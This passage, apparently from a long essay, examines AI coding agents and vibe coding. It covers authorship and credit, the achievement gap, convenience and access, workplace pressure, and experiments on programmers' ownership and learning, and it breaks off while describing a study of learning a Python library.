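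Compilers have bugs too. Eline (2026) notes in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* that no major compiler has a formal proof of correctness. The testing tool CSmith found many bugs in ordinary C optimizers and none in the proven optimizer of the CompCert compiler. According to Eline, compilers differ from models in how they can be repaired. A compiler's maintainers can find the faulty lines, fix them and add a test that stops the bug from coming back. Nobody can yet trace a model's mistake to particular weights, the numbers it learned in training, and correct them.

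The way people work with agents also counts against the analogy. A C programmer keeps her C and throws the machine code away because she can regenerate it from the C, whereas people who use agents mostly keep the Python and throw the conversation away. If English had become the source code, the volunteer could delete the Python and get the same tracker back from her messages. Loukides could not imagine a program that might stop working because someone recompiled it from unchanged source. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* calls source code a "repository of determinism", a text that people can read to learn exactly what the computer is doing, and then correct.

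### Counting the choices

A small calculation shows how much a request can leave open. Suppose that the tracker involves exactly twelve choices, each with two options and none depending on another. The volunteer's prompt settles four of them. Members record their own loans, each physical tool gets its own entry, loans last seven days and not fourteen, and a loan is late from the day after the due date. The prompt says nothing about these eight:

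- whether visitors can see members' phone numbers
- whether a member with a late tool may borrow another
- whether members can renew a loan
- whether members can reserve a tool that is out
- whether the tracker keeps or deletes the record of a finished loan
- whether it sends reminders
- whether a tool under repair stays on the public list
- whether former members' names stay on their old loans

Twelve two-way choices allow 2^12 = 4,096 different trackers. Fixing four of those choices leaves 2^8 = 256 trackers that do what she asked, and the model writes one of them. If she has an opinion on all eight open questions and the model guesses each correctly nine times in ten, it has a 0.9^8, or about 43%, chance of getting them all right. So even a model that guesses this well will more often than not give her a tracker that differs in some way from the one she would have chosen.

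She can take back some of the agent's choices by reading its code. In the first diff she notices the visible phone numbers and has the agent hide them. She sees that the code deletes finished loans, which would erase the history of the cracked drill, and rejects that too. She also sees that members with a late tool can borrow another, and after thinking about it she leaves that alone. She has now settled seven choices, and 2^5 = 32 possible trackers fit them. The choice she left alone counts as much as the two she changed, because she knew there was an alternative. If she had scrolled past it, she would have the same code without having made that choice.

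She could also do this without reading code, by asking the agent to list every decision it made that she hadn't specified and answering the list in English. Someone who can't program could do the same, although the list will include only what the model identifies as decisions. Writing code by hand doesn't guarantee a deliberate choice either. When the volunteer typed `>=` by mistake, she determined the rule for late tools without choosing it.

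Real choices are rarely independent or limited to two options, and some matter much more than others. The number 256 also overstates the variety people would get, since a model doesn't pick at random and will probably give most people who send that prompt much the same tracker.

Even a perfect count would measure control, which is different from credit. A settings page with twelve switches would let the volunteer pick any of the 4,096 trackers, and she would control every choice without having written any of the program. A writer can also deserve credit without controlling every choice. In an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang recalls that Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* with the I Ching, the Chinese book of divination. Whenever Dick had to decide what happened next, he threw coins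 and consulted the passage they pointed to. He is still the author because he wrote the book. Chiang adds that the coins didn't help Dick write any faster.

Credit depends on what a person contributed and how much skill it took. Someone who works out that a hand-over should be recorded as a return followed by a new loan has made one of twelve choices, but that choice may deserve more credit than the other eleven combined.

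### Architect, director or patron

People already credit those who direct work that others carry out. They consider a building its architect's work even though she lays no bricks. She decides where the walls and stairs go, knows enough about materials to tell whether her plans will work, and visits the site and makes the builders redo their mistakes. The volunteer who writes a specification, reads the diffs and sends back the phone numbers does something similar. Her claim weakens with each decision she leaves to the AI, just as an architect who let the builder choose the number of floors would have trouble calling the building her design.

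Some film directors don't act, operate the camera or write the script. Much of a director's job is watching takes, rejecting most of them, and asking for another with something changed. Directing shows that selection can shape a work, and careful vibe coders work in a similar way. But a director sees the whole film before it comes out, while a vibe coder sees only the screens she opens.

A director also shares the credit with the actors and camera crew. With an agent, it isn't clear that there is anyone to share it with. In an interview with Big Think, the philosopher Sven Nyholm considers a politician whose staff write her speeches, then imagines AI doing the writing instead. He suggests that one might then have to say no one really deserves the credit. The companies and the many programmers whose code went into the model's training surely contributed something to the tracker, but none of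 them knew about the tool library.

A patron says what she wants, pays for it, and accepts or refuses the result. Someone who types one sentence to an AI and keeps whatever comes back is a patron. Patrons do contribute, because the work exists only because they wanted it, and those with good taste get better paintings, but people don't say that the patrons painted them.

### Whether the idea is enough

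Hall's *On Making* is about the experience of being a patron. He opens by showing off a passage from his science fiction novel, a woodcut, a rebuilt front deck and some code from an adventure game. Then he admits an AI produced all of it except the deck, which he paid craftsmen to build. He says he is uncomfortable claiming any of it. Some people who hire a contractor say "I put in a new front deck", but Hall would say he had one put in, and he talks about code he gets from Claude the same way. As a manager, he never said he had built a product, only that his team had.

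Hall contrasts this with a flash-card program that his wife wanted for learning Spanish. He asked Claude a few questions but told it not to generate any code, and wrote the 177 lines himself, which he estimates took about fifty times longer. He is prouder of those lines than of anything Claude has written for him. His wife started the project, but she wouldn't tell her book club that she wrote a flash-card system. Hall accepts that prompting takes skill, but he thinks it is the skill of getting someone else to make something.

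Then he turns to compilers and finds his position harder to defend. He wrote a short C program that prints Fibonacci numbers, asked Claude to translate it into assembly, and ran the result, which worked. He felt he had written the program, even though Claude had written the assembly. So the same model seemed a tool in one case and a maker in the other. He wonders whether the difference is that people talk to an AI as they would to an employee, but ends without an answer.

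Whether an AI counts as a tool may depend on how much the person has decided before handing over the work, rather than on how human the conversation sounds. Hall's C code had already fixed everything the Fibonacci program would print, so Claude had only a compiler's choices left to make. His prompt for the adventure game asked for a fantasy world, roaming monsters and a few other things, and left thousands of decisions about the game to the model.

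Others reply to Hall that authorship lies in the idea, not the typing, and some students claim the ideas but not the code. Chiang disagrees. He says that having the idea of a flying car doesn't make someone its inventor, and that the same goes for books. He imagines a kiosk where a customer describes a plot and a hidden librarian finds the closest existing book, changes the names and hands it over. The customer isn't the author, even if she has no idea how the kiosk works. Chiang thinks that authors must have thought about every sentence. This standard is too strict for software, since programmers routinely use large amounts of code they have never read. But his point about the flying car applies well to software, because most of the difficulty of making a tracker, like that of making a car, is in turning the idea into a working product.

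Sarkar's *Intention Is All You Need* (2024) offers a more ambitious version of the idea reply. He argues that if AI takes over specifying behaviour, a programmer is someone who forms authentic and meaningful intentions for what software should do. He sees a kind of freedom in this, because programs used to take so long to write that they had to be useful, and now people can make them to explore or to throw away.

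But Sarkar doesn't think having an intention is the easy part, and he thinks AI affects what people intend. He cites several studies in which people who used generative AI produced more similar work, and calls the effect "mechanised convergence". A single user may not notice it, because each suggestion pushes only slightly towards the usual answer. The tool library volunteer may never have thought about reminders until the tracker had them, but she will then think of them as part of her design.

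He also argues that intentions often form while people work against something that resists them, as a carpenter works with the grain of the wood. Programmers who explore a problem in code often start without a clear goal and find one by writing. In *Does AI Herald the End of Creative Coding?*, McCormack and Krol make the same case for artists who write programs to produce images or sound. Code is their material, as clay is a potter's, and none of them begins with a finished idea and simply carries it out. McCormack and Krol say agents move the creative work from "code-as-material to prompt-as-specification". They think working with an agent may become an art of its own, but that it won't be creative coding.

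McCormack and Krol weaken their argument by saying early in the paper that audiences of creative coding appreciate what the code produces, not the code itself, and later resting their case on a tradition of treating code as the aesthetic object. If only the output matters, artists could use the running program and the changes they ask for as their material instead. McCormack and Krol also see large gains for experienced coders, who can finish days of work in minutes, move a piece from a simple language to a faster one, and revive old works. They expect interesting new art as long as the artist and her code remain central.

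They suggest that the loss may matter less in engineering, where people want clarity. Yet the volunteer didn't see that she needed one entry per drill until she came to write the code, so a programmer can meet resistance from the material in dull software too. An agent removes the resistance she would have met before there was anything to look at, but some remains, because she also gets ideas from a working tracker that does the wrong thing.

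### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, offer a way to judge these cases that doesn't depend on how anybody feels about them. They argue that automation can leave workplaces producing good results that no worker can claim as an achievement, and they call this an achievement gap. Building partly on Bradford's account of achievement, they judge an achievement by four things:

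- the value of the output
- the person's causal contribution, which must be significant and not mostly luck
- the cost of her commitment, in effort, time, attention or stress
- whether she acted voluntarily

None of these criteria settles the matter alone. A lottery winner fails the second because, although she needed a ticket to win, the rest was luck. Effort or sacrifice matters only when it isn't arbitrary, so nobody earns extra praise by making a task harder for no reason, and finding an easier way can be an achievement.

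How much automation takes away from workers depends on their new role. People who maintain the machines lose a lot, as do those who follow the machines' instructions, like warehouse workers on a route that an algorithm planned. Danaher and Nyholm make an exception for supervisors, such as engineers who design a car that robots then build. But even supervisors can lose something. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned strategies that surprised the people who built and supervised it. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that these people weren't responsible for its particular winning moves.

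Supervised AI coding fits the exception fairly well. The tracker is as valuable as before, and the volunteer took it on freely, which is less true of an employee whose manager insists on using agents. Her contribution is significant wherever the result would have been different without her, as with the seven-day loans and the hidden phone numbers. She spends less effort, but much of the saving is in typing, and reading diffs also takes effort. The AlphaGo problem arises in the parts she neither specified nor examined. If the agent finds an elegant way to store the loans and she approves it without understanding it, the elegance isn't her achievement. So the gap is partial, and it grows as she reads the diffs less carefully.

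Vibe coding does worse, mainly on causal contribution. A good agent produces a working tracker fairly reliably, so the lottery comparison isn't quite right. But buying a drill in a shop is also a reliable way to get one, and nobody calls that an achievement. The quality of the vibe coder's result doesn't come from her own skill. When she pastes an error message back without comment, she also comes close to taking instructions from the machine. In the Big Think interview, Nyholm recalls the Google DeepMind employee who sat across from Lee Sedol and placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. He didn't need to be good at Go, and nobody gave him any credit for the win.

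Not all vibe coders work like that. The woman who built the school-trips app wrote a specification, tested the app and corrected its bugs, though she lacked the background to judge the code. By Danaher and Nyholm's criteria, she contributed more than a programmer who approves every diff without reading it. She can claim credit for the design, the testing and the knowledge of what a school needs when it organizes a trip.

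Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that people can deserve blame for a bad outcome through carelessness alone, but deserve credit for a good one only if they put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice. If a volunteer vibe codes the tracker in ten minutes and it exposes members' phone numbers, the members can reasonably blame her. If it works perfectly, she may deserve thanks for bothering, but not much credit for the programming.

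*Workplace automation without achievement gaps* argues that the idea of an achievement gap rests on conceptual ambiguities, and that such gaps are less worrying than widespread automation itself. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter distinguishes the weak claim that automation may create some achievement gaps from the strong claim that it may reduce the possibilities for achievement overall. Vibe coding supports the weak claim whenever a programmer uses it for work she would otherwise have done herself. Whether it supports the strong claim also depends on what she does with the time she saves, and on people like the maker of the school-trips app, who had no programming achievements to lose.

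## Convenience, access and who gets to choose

People often give up achievements for ease, and few regret buying butter instead of making it. So even if programmers can take less credit for software written with an AI agent, the trade may be worthwhile. Critics of convenience reply that the easier way also leaves out things people never counted as part of the product.

### What a device leaves out

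The philosopher Albert Borgmann (1984), in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, compared two ways of heating a house. In Montana a century earlier, families felled trees, split and stacked the logs, and lit the stove every morning. Central heating provides warmth without any of that work, but the stove also gave each family member a job and gave the house a centre. Borgmann calls the stove a "thing" because nobody could have its warmth without the work and company that came with it. He calls central heating a "device" because it delivers a single good, the "commodity", through machinery that the household neither sees nor needs to understand. He calls the replacement of things by devices the "device paradigm" and considers it the basic pattern of modern technology.

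A coding agent fits this pattern closely. Borgmann points out that a device's machinery can change completely without bothering its users, as when a quartz watch replaces a spring-driven one. The tool library's volunteer could likewise switch from one company's agent to another's and still get a tracker. When she coded the tracker by hand, she came to understand its rules, and she couldn't have written it without understanding at least some of them. An agent lets her have the tracker without that understanding.

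Yet Borgmann's argument is awkward for people who defend hand-coding. He considers the reply that people could learn how their devices work, and answers that such knowledge would remain "entirely cerebral" and involve no bodily skill, care or repair. Programming is itself among the most cerebral kinds of work. He also thought that many, perhaps most, professional programmers of his day were already ignorant of the underlying machinery.

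His main example of what people lost is a wheelwright's shop in England, which its last owner, George Sturt, described in a memoir. Sturt looked for timber with the right natural curve and shaped each cart to the soil of a particular farm and the temper of a particular customer. When machines arrived, the work became less interesting but "far more sure in its results". The closest thing in software to Sturt's knowledge of farms is knowing that the long ladder always comes back late because two members share a roof, rather than knowing Python. A volunteer learns such things by spending her Saturdays in the shed, whether she writes the code by hand or supervises an agent.

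Borgmann didn't want people to give up central heating. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life*, the book this chapter comes from, he credits technology with conquering hunger and disease. He wanted people to keep some demanding activities, which he called focal practices, alongside their devices. His model, according to *Devices of Engagement*, is running, which engages a runner's mind and body in the place she runs through. He also thought focal practices and consumption compete. O'Brien (2012), in *Focal Things*, quotes a passage saying that neither can substitute for the other, and that "if one expands, the other must shrink".

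### The tram and the stairs

In *The Tyranny of Convenience* (2018), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, worries about how ease affects people's choices. He admits that he prefers to brew his own coffee but hardly ever does, because instant is so convenient. He argues that once people own a washing machine, washing by hand seems irrational to them, and every task that still takes the old amount of time irritates them. Climbing a mountain differs from taking the tram to the same summit, and Wu thinks people who always take the tram come to care only about outcomes. At the extreme they "only arrange what will be done", which he calls a flimsy basis for a life. Years before coding agents existed, he listed writing code, along with carving wood, among the activities that offer meaningful resistance.

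Wu concedes that convenience often opens up possibilities, especially for people whose lives are hardest, and he asks only that people choose the inconvenient way more often. That is sensible, but it doesn't follow that the volunteer should make programming one of her inconvenient choices, since she may already climb mountains at weekends. A good head teacher also spends her working life arranging what others will do, and few people would call that flimsy.

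Carlos Baquero, a computer scientist at the University of Porto, gives programmers a more specific reason to take the hard way. In *The Last Solo Programmers*, published in Communications of the ACM, he compares a programmer who can delegate to an AI with an able-bodied person choosing between the stairs and the elevator. The elevator is easier, but the person who takes it loses fitness. Baquero thinks programmers lose something by delegating too. Unless a task is mundane, the generated code often doesn't quite do what the programmer intended, and someone with little practice at writing code may not notice. Those who start delegating early may never learn to program.

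Baquero doesn't object to tools, so his argument is narrower than his title suggests. A carpenter with a power saw is still a carpenter as long as she uses it to cut pieces to dimensions she has planned, rather than having a machine design the table for her. By that standard, AI coding is fine for someone who supplies the plan and checks the result. The case against vibe coding also depends on how long people will need to catch the AI's mistakes. Baquero mentions the comptometer, a mechanical calculator on which a trained operator could press several keys at once. Schools trained more than 20,000 operators a year in the 1920s, and the skill has since died out. He means this as a warning, but it is hard to say who is worse off.

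His word "able-bodied" also matters, because an elevator takes some people to floors they could not otherwise reach, and nobody tells them to use the stairs.

### Drudgery

Much of the time programmers spend on code was never a rewarding challenge. *On the topic of ending uncreating and AI agents*, an essay by a researcher who teaches at Imperial College London, uses the word "uncreating" for work that is useless but unavoidable. The researcher's favourite example is loading data. Before students could try to answer a question in machine learning, they had to load, clean and convert one dataset after another. At hackathons, where teams build a program in a day or two, they spent the first few hours getting user logins to work. To draw a graph, programmers had to search a plotting library's documentation for the names of its options.

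None of this gave anyone the kind of understanding that Naur valued. A programmer who spends an hour learning the name of an option in a plotting library learns about the library and nothing about the experiment. If an agent does that work instead, the defenders of hand-coding lose very little, and Brooks, who called finding small bugs "just work", might have welcomed the change.

But the same essay argues that nobody can be an architect without laying bricks. The researcher thinks resisting the temptation to accept thousands of generated lines and move on will separate future architects from people who are merely good at prompting. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint about uncreating, since a beginner can't tell in advance which tasks will teach her something. Fixing the missing bracket taught the volunteer next to nothing. Searching for the `>=` looked like the same sort of nuisance,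 but it made her work out when a loan is late.

### People who could not program before

Ordinary people wrote programs before AI could help them. In *Software for One*, Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) remembers his parents, neither of whom worked in computing, writing small BASIC programs on a Commodore home computer to automate repetitive parts of their jobs. The programs didn't need a market or other users. He thinks AI has made writing such programs practical again.

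In *An app can be a home-cooked meal* (2020), the novelist Robin Sloan describes building a messaging app for his family after the one they used shut down. Four people downloaded it. He calls himself "the programming equivalent of a home cook". Most people who learn to cook don't intend to become chefs, and he sees no reason why programming should be different. He most valued that the app would never change unless his family wanted it to. In *Five years of home-cooked apps* (2025), he observes that most commercial apps have changed while his has stayed the same, and he compares Claude to a food processor for the home cook.

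Sloan could already program, so he traded some difficulty for some speed. The case for AI-written code is stronger for people who couldn't. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights activist who is broadly sceptical of AI, makes this case in Pluralistic's *AI and amateurism* (2026). He argues that however much developers consult people unlike themselves, they can't capture those people's needs as faithfully as the people can themselves. A journalist told him about vibe coding an app that no company would have built, which shows the details of every plane that flies over the journalist's house. Doctorow groups vibe coding with earlier tools, such as HyperCard and Scratch, that let non-programmers decide how their own computers behave. But he is alarmed when companies put vibe-coded software into products that the public relies on.

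On this argument, vibe coding can give people more agency, contrary to the usual complaint. A vibe coder makes far fewer of the choices in her program than a programmer would, but many more than she would if she picked an app from an app store.

The best evidence on such people comes from *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), a survey of 162 vibe coders divided equally between non-developers, novices and professionals. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that vibe coding let them build software they couldn't have built otherwise. The median was 5 among non-developers, 4 among novices and 3 among professionals. All three groups agreed to about the same extent that vibe coding was fun and creatively satisfying. Among the non-developers, 46% never coded in any other way, and they mostly made hobby projects and small scripts. Because the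 survey recruited only people who already vibe coded, it probably missed many who had tried it and given up.

Fawzy and colleagues call the result "partially democratising" because access to making software has spread faster than the ability to check it. Non-developers were more likely than other groups to abandon a bug because they couldn't understand the code, and they were the only group in which anyone reported never checking the code before use. Differences in checking had more to do with practice than with group. People who spent more hours a week coding without AI checked AI-written code more often. This gives Baquero's stairs analogy some support, although careful people may be more inclined to do both.

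How much this matters has changed quickly. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a vibe coder who pasted 31 error messages in a row into the AI, and concludes that non-professionals would struggle to make complex software that way. Yet in mid-2025 Mike Masnick, who edits the blog Techdirt, built himself a task manager with "zero coding skills", as he put it in *How I Built A Task Management Tool For Almost Nothing* (2025). By November 2026 the historian Tom Scheinfeldt (2026), in *Vibe coding, one year later*, had made a swimming log, a recipe box and a notes app without looking at any code. He still set up the code repository and the hosting himself, which would stop many people. The woman who made the school-trips app also had some training. According to *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*, the app was the culmination of an online course on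 Google's AI tools in which she produced more than twenty pieces of work, and the tool still made significant mistakes.

Scheinfeldt found that vibe coding works best when the maker is also the user. A year earlier he had built a scheduling app for other academics, and Claude's questions about them made him feel that he understood them. He later decided that he had built the app around his own preferences and skipped the most important part of the design, listening to the academics. The volunteer's tracker falls somewhere in between, because she borrows tools herself but the phone numbers belong to other people. The stakes are higher still in medicine, where *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) describes early promise, with important caveats, in health apps made by doctors with little or no coding experience.

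People who make their own software also depend on companies they don't control. Huxiu's *AI编程未打破软件权力壁垒，个人软件创造仍受平台商业化约束* (2026), a Chinese summary of an essay in *The Atlantic*, describes how Ian Bogost, a game designer who learned to program as a child, made a countdown timer for his watch. Apple doesn't let outside programs use its continuous vibrating alert, so he settled for a single buzz. Apple also charges developers $99 a year. Users depend on AI companies in a different way, because a finished tracker keeps running if the agent that wrote it disappears, but a volunteer who can't read the code will need another agent to change it.

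### One program or ten

Agents might also let people do more making, because they free up time for other projects. Suppose the volunteer has 20 free hours. She can spend all of them writing the tracker by hand, or she can vibe code it in two hours and use the other 18 to make nine more programs, such as a repair log, a rota for Saturdays and a guide to which blade fits which saw. These numbers are invented, but they aren't outlandish. Bogost made his app for recording the side dishes at barbecue restaurants in two days, and it would once have taken him several weeks of full-time work.

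She gets the tracker either way. Let *h* be what an hour of hand-coding is worth to her apart from the program, including whatever she learns, and let *p* be the same for an hour of prompting. Let *E* be the value of the nine extra programs. Hand-coding is the better use of the time if

20 × (h − p) > E

The nine extra programs are probably worth much less than nine trackers, because she will build the most useful program first. If each program is worth half as much as the one before, the nine extras are together worth 1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/512 of a tracker, or just under one tracker. An hour of hand-coding then has to be worth more than an hour of prompting by about a twentieth of the tracker's value.

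Whether it does depends on how the hours are spent. Sloan built his family's app in about a week and spent roughly half of that on code-signing, the procedure by which Apple verifies who made an app. If half of the volunteer's hours also go to tasks like this and are worth nothing in themselves, the left side of the inequality falls to 10*h* − 20*p*. If an hour of prompting is worth half as much as a good hour of coding, the left side is then zero, and a single extra program that somebody uses makes the ten programs the better choice.

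The ten programs are worth less than the hand-coded tracker if *p* is close to zero, as it may be when the volunteer types a sentence, waits and accepts the result. They are also worth less if nobody opens the other nine after the first week. Sloan (2026) describes this kind of output with a phrase from Max Kreminski, who calls AI-assisted writing "sparse in expressive intent" when the writer produces a lot of text without making a matching number of creative decisions. If the volunteer settles four of the twelve choices in each program, the ten programs contain forty of her choices and the hand-coded tracker only twelve. But she had already thought of those four before she started, and the other eight include the ones that would have taught her something about the library.

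Ten programs make for the better life only if she keeps deciding things after the first version runs. She has to use each program, notice what is wrong with it, change it, and drop the ones she doesn't need. Adam Waxman, who wrote *Software for One* (2026), seems to have worked this way. He made five personal apps in six months, and one, which turned a sleep consultant's plan for his child into a live schedule, took a week of evenings. One program makes for the better life only if she spends most of the 20 hours working out a problem that she wants to understand.

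Several people do report making more. In *The AI Issue*, a laid-off programmer who writes the newsletter Esoteriat (2026) says he built "vastly more" than he would have otherwise, including an invitation manager for his card game and a new version of his own shorthand. But such reports come from enthusiasts, and someone who saved 18 hours and spent them answering email has no reason to write an essay about it. Wu quotes Betty Friedan's 1963 remark that the American housewife, despite all her appliances, "probably spends more time on housework than her grandmother". If the library's committee learns that a program takes two hours, it may well ask the volunteer for ten programs, so she would make more without having chosen to.

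### Employees and students

An employer can do what the committee does, and an employee has less room to refuse. Vivek Haldar's *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?* discusses a *New York Times* report on programmers at Amazon. Three engineers told the newspaper that managers had increasingly pushed them to use AI over the past year, and that the company had raised output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. Some said they felt like bystanders in their own jobs, though others welcomed the change. The economist Lawrence Katz said that a complicated project used to take a month or two, during which nobody could monitor the programmer closely. That gave programmers slack, and some used the time to think.

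At a company like that, a programmer who writes the code herself will miss a target that assumes an agent, even if no rule forbids hand-coding. Refusing to use AI may also keep people from getting hired. *Esoteriat* reports that its author couldn't realistically interview without knowing how to vibe code. Doctorow contrasts this with the early web, which workers demanded that their bosses let them use. He writes that the keenest supporters of AI are now bosses, and that they threaten workers who don't use it enough.

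In manuscripts written in 1844, Karl Marx argued that wage workers are alienated because they don't own what they make or direct their own activity during working hours. Their work becomes a means of getting by when it could have been an exercise of human powers. He thought a sign of alienated work was that people avoid it as soon as nothing compels them to do it. Programming for an employer has always involved some alienation, since the engineer who hand-coded a payroll system in 2015 neither owned it nor chose it. But many programmers also write code unpaid at weekends, so programming itself doesn't seem to be alienating by Marx's test.

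Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, applied this line of thought to modern offices and factories in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers separate the conception of work from its execution, so that a few people plan while the rest carry out the plans, lose skills and become cheaper to replace. Frederick Taylor had openly recommended this separation in the early twentieth century. Braverman thought machines make it easier but don't require it. He discussed machine tools that cut metal by following a program. Skilled machinists could have written the programs, but firms generally gave that job to office staff and left the machinists to tend the machines.

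On Braverman's account, coding agents could improve or worsen a programmer's position. If the agent does the execution and the programmer keeps the conception, she has moved up, but the conception may belong to somebody else. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, relays the words of a junior engineer in San Francisco who had become "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing his manager's instructions on to the AI. The supervising volunteer uses the same tool but decides what the tracker is for, whereas the engineer decides very little. Programmers had reason to fear this long before AI. Haldar traces the wish to run software like a factory to the 1968 NATO conference on software engineering, where Doug McIlroy called for mass-production techniques.

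Borgmann knew Marx's view but rejected it as an account of what had gone wrong. He thought the crucial change was that life had been split into commodity and hidden machinery, regardless of who owned the machinery. If the members of a cooperative voted to have agents write all their code, Marx and Braverman would see little to object to, while Borgmann would think the members had lost much the same thing as Amazon's engineers.

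Two cases suggest that control over the work isn't all that matters. Desikan describes Willison as about as senior and independent as an engineer can be. Willison chooses his own projects and hours, yet running four agents at once wears him out by about 11 in the morning. Bogost had no boss for his small programs either. He enjoyed working back and forth with an AI, but felt less in control when newer agents began to build whole programs by themselves. Scheinfeldt answers that Bogost is nostalgic for the kind of programming he grew up with, and says of himself, "I just want the app." They want different things from programming, and neither has a manager deciding this for him. Control therefore seems to matter more than the tool for the Amazon engineers, who complain mainly about targets and deadlines, and less for people who already had it.

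Students share some of the employee's problem. The Imperial College researcher now asks students to have an agent produce an interactive page for every experiment, and holds them responsible for the accuracy of the results. This is reasonable, because the students aren't there to learn how to build pages. But a student who wanted to build each page by hand would fall behind the others, as would a student who wrote code by hand in a programming course whose assignments had grown to match what an agent can do.

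A hobbyist faces none of these pressures and can refuse AI for as long as she likes, provided she knows how to program. Baquero expects fewer people in each generation to learn by working through a book or a class and then tackling harder and harder problems. A volunteer who has only ever vibe coded would need months of learning before she could write the tracker by hand, so she is much less free to choose between writing it herself and using AI than someone who learned to program before 2025.

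## What controlled experiments found about ownership, motivation and learning

Critics of AI coding predict that people who let AI write their code will understand their programs less, enjoy the work less and feel less attached to the result. Researchers have begun to test these predictions by giving AI to some people and not others, then comparing what they remember and how they feel about the work.

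### Where the feeling of ownership comes from

In *The State of Psychological Ownership*, Pierce, Kostova and Dirks argue that people come to feel a thing is theirs, whether or not it is physical, by controlling it, getting to know it intimately and investing themselves in it. They trace the feeling to a few basic motives, such as the wish to have an effect on the world and to have a place of one's own.

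The tool library's volunteer does all of this when she codes the tracker by hand. She decides how it behaves, knows why it treats a hand-over as a return and a new loan, and gives up her weekends to it. If she supervises an agent, she keeps much of the control but puts in less of herself, and she knows the code only as well as she reads the diffs. If she vibe codes, she knows the tracker about as well as any borrower does. The theory therefore predicts that she will feel less ownership with each step away from the code. It doesn't predict that the feeling disappears, because even a vibe coder who spends a weekend asking for changes has put something of herself into the tracker.

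*The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) tested how labour affects the value people place on things. In four studies, people assembled IKEA boxes, folded origami or built Lego sets, and valued what they had made more highly for having made it. In the box experiment, as described in Coglode's *We’ll pay disproportionately more for something we’ve helped create*, 52 people received a box either ready-made or in pieces, and those who assembled theirs bid 63% more for it. IKEA boxes come with instructions, so labour raised the builders' bids even though they made hardly any choices. Someone who writes a careful specification and leaves the code to an agent makes many choices but does little of the building.

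The effect faded when people took their creations apart or failed to finish them. This matters for people who can't program well. A volunteer who gives up on hand-coding a tracker after three weekends will probably not love it, but could become fond of one they finished by vibe coding.

Norton and colleagues also found that people rated their own amateurish origami about as highly as experts' work and expected others to agree. This looks like a bias, so people's attachment to what they build is poor evidence of how good it is. It may also be poor evidence of how worthwhile it was to build.

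### Students writing C with and without ChatGPT

The most direct test of ownership in programming comes from the University of New South Wales. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 59 computer science students, most of them beginners, 30 minutes to complete three short C programs that were each missing one function. One group could use ChatGPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. Automated tests graded the code.

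Straight afterwards the students answered ten open questions without seeing their code. Some were about general programming concepts and others about the details of their own solutions. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later, and three markers who didn't know which group a student belonged to scored the answers. Bergh and Vassar excluded one student who never used the ChatGPT on offer and three who never reached the last task, which left 29 students with ChatGPT and 26 without.

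| Measure | ChatGPT | Web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall score, straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall score, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Could accurately recall a line of their own code, straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Could recall no line at all, 48 hours later | 41% | 4% |
| Average time on the three tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Share of the code they called their own | 45% | 81% |
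| Psychological ownership, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

After 48 hours, the web-search students recalled more than the ChatGPT students. The gap was 0.77 in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen web-search student would outscore a randomly chosen ChatGPT student about seven times in ten.

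Both groups forgot at about the same rate over the two days, so the ChatGPT students remembered less because they had learned less to begin with. Bergh and Vassar can't say whether this was because those students thought less hard or because they spent eight fewer minutes on the problems. The researchers chose not to adjust for time because using ChatGPT had shortened it. The students' own ratings of mental effort suggest that the ChatGPT group thought less hard. Both groups found the later tasks more difficult, but reported effort rose much less in the ChatGPT group.

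Naur's idea of understanding a program included being able to justify it and change it intelligently, which is very different from remembering a line of C. A good programmer may forget the exact line and still know why it is there. But the quiz also covered concepts, and a student who can recall nothing of a function she submitted ten minutes earlier probably cannot explain it.

All three ownership measures fell. For the third, which is not in the table, students rated who the author was on a scale from themselves alone to the tool alone. Half of the web-search group claimed sole authorship, compared with two of the 29 ChatGPT students. Eleven of the ChatGPT students named ChatGPT as the main author or an equal one.

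The average of 45% probably describes few of these students well. Fifteen of the 29 pasted the task into ChatGPT and accepted its solution, while the other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first fifteen had each called 10% of the code their own and the other fourteen 82%:

(15 × 10 + 14 × 82) / 29 ≈ 45

Answers split like this would also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 36 points, and the actual one was 39. Bergh and Vassar didn't plan to compare the two ways of using ChatGPT, but their figures don't rule out that students who wrote their own code with ChatGPT's help felt nearly as much ownership as those without AI.

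The lower figure also doesn't seem harmful in itself, since a student who pastes in ChatGPT's function is correct to say that little of it is hers. Unlike the people who overrated their origami, these students seem to have judged their contribution sensibly. The loss was that they contributed less, and their questionnaire answers reflected this.

### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested working programmers instead of students. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so they had no commercial incentive to find that AI coding does harm. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. One task was to write a timer that prints a message every second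 while other functions run, and the other was to fetch records and handle missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to both tasks on request.

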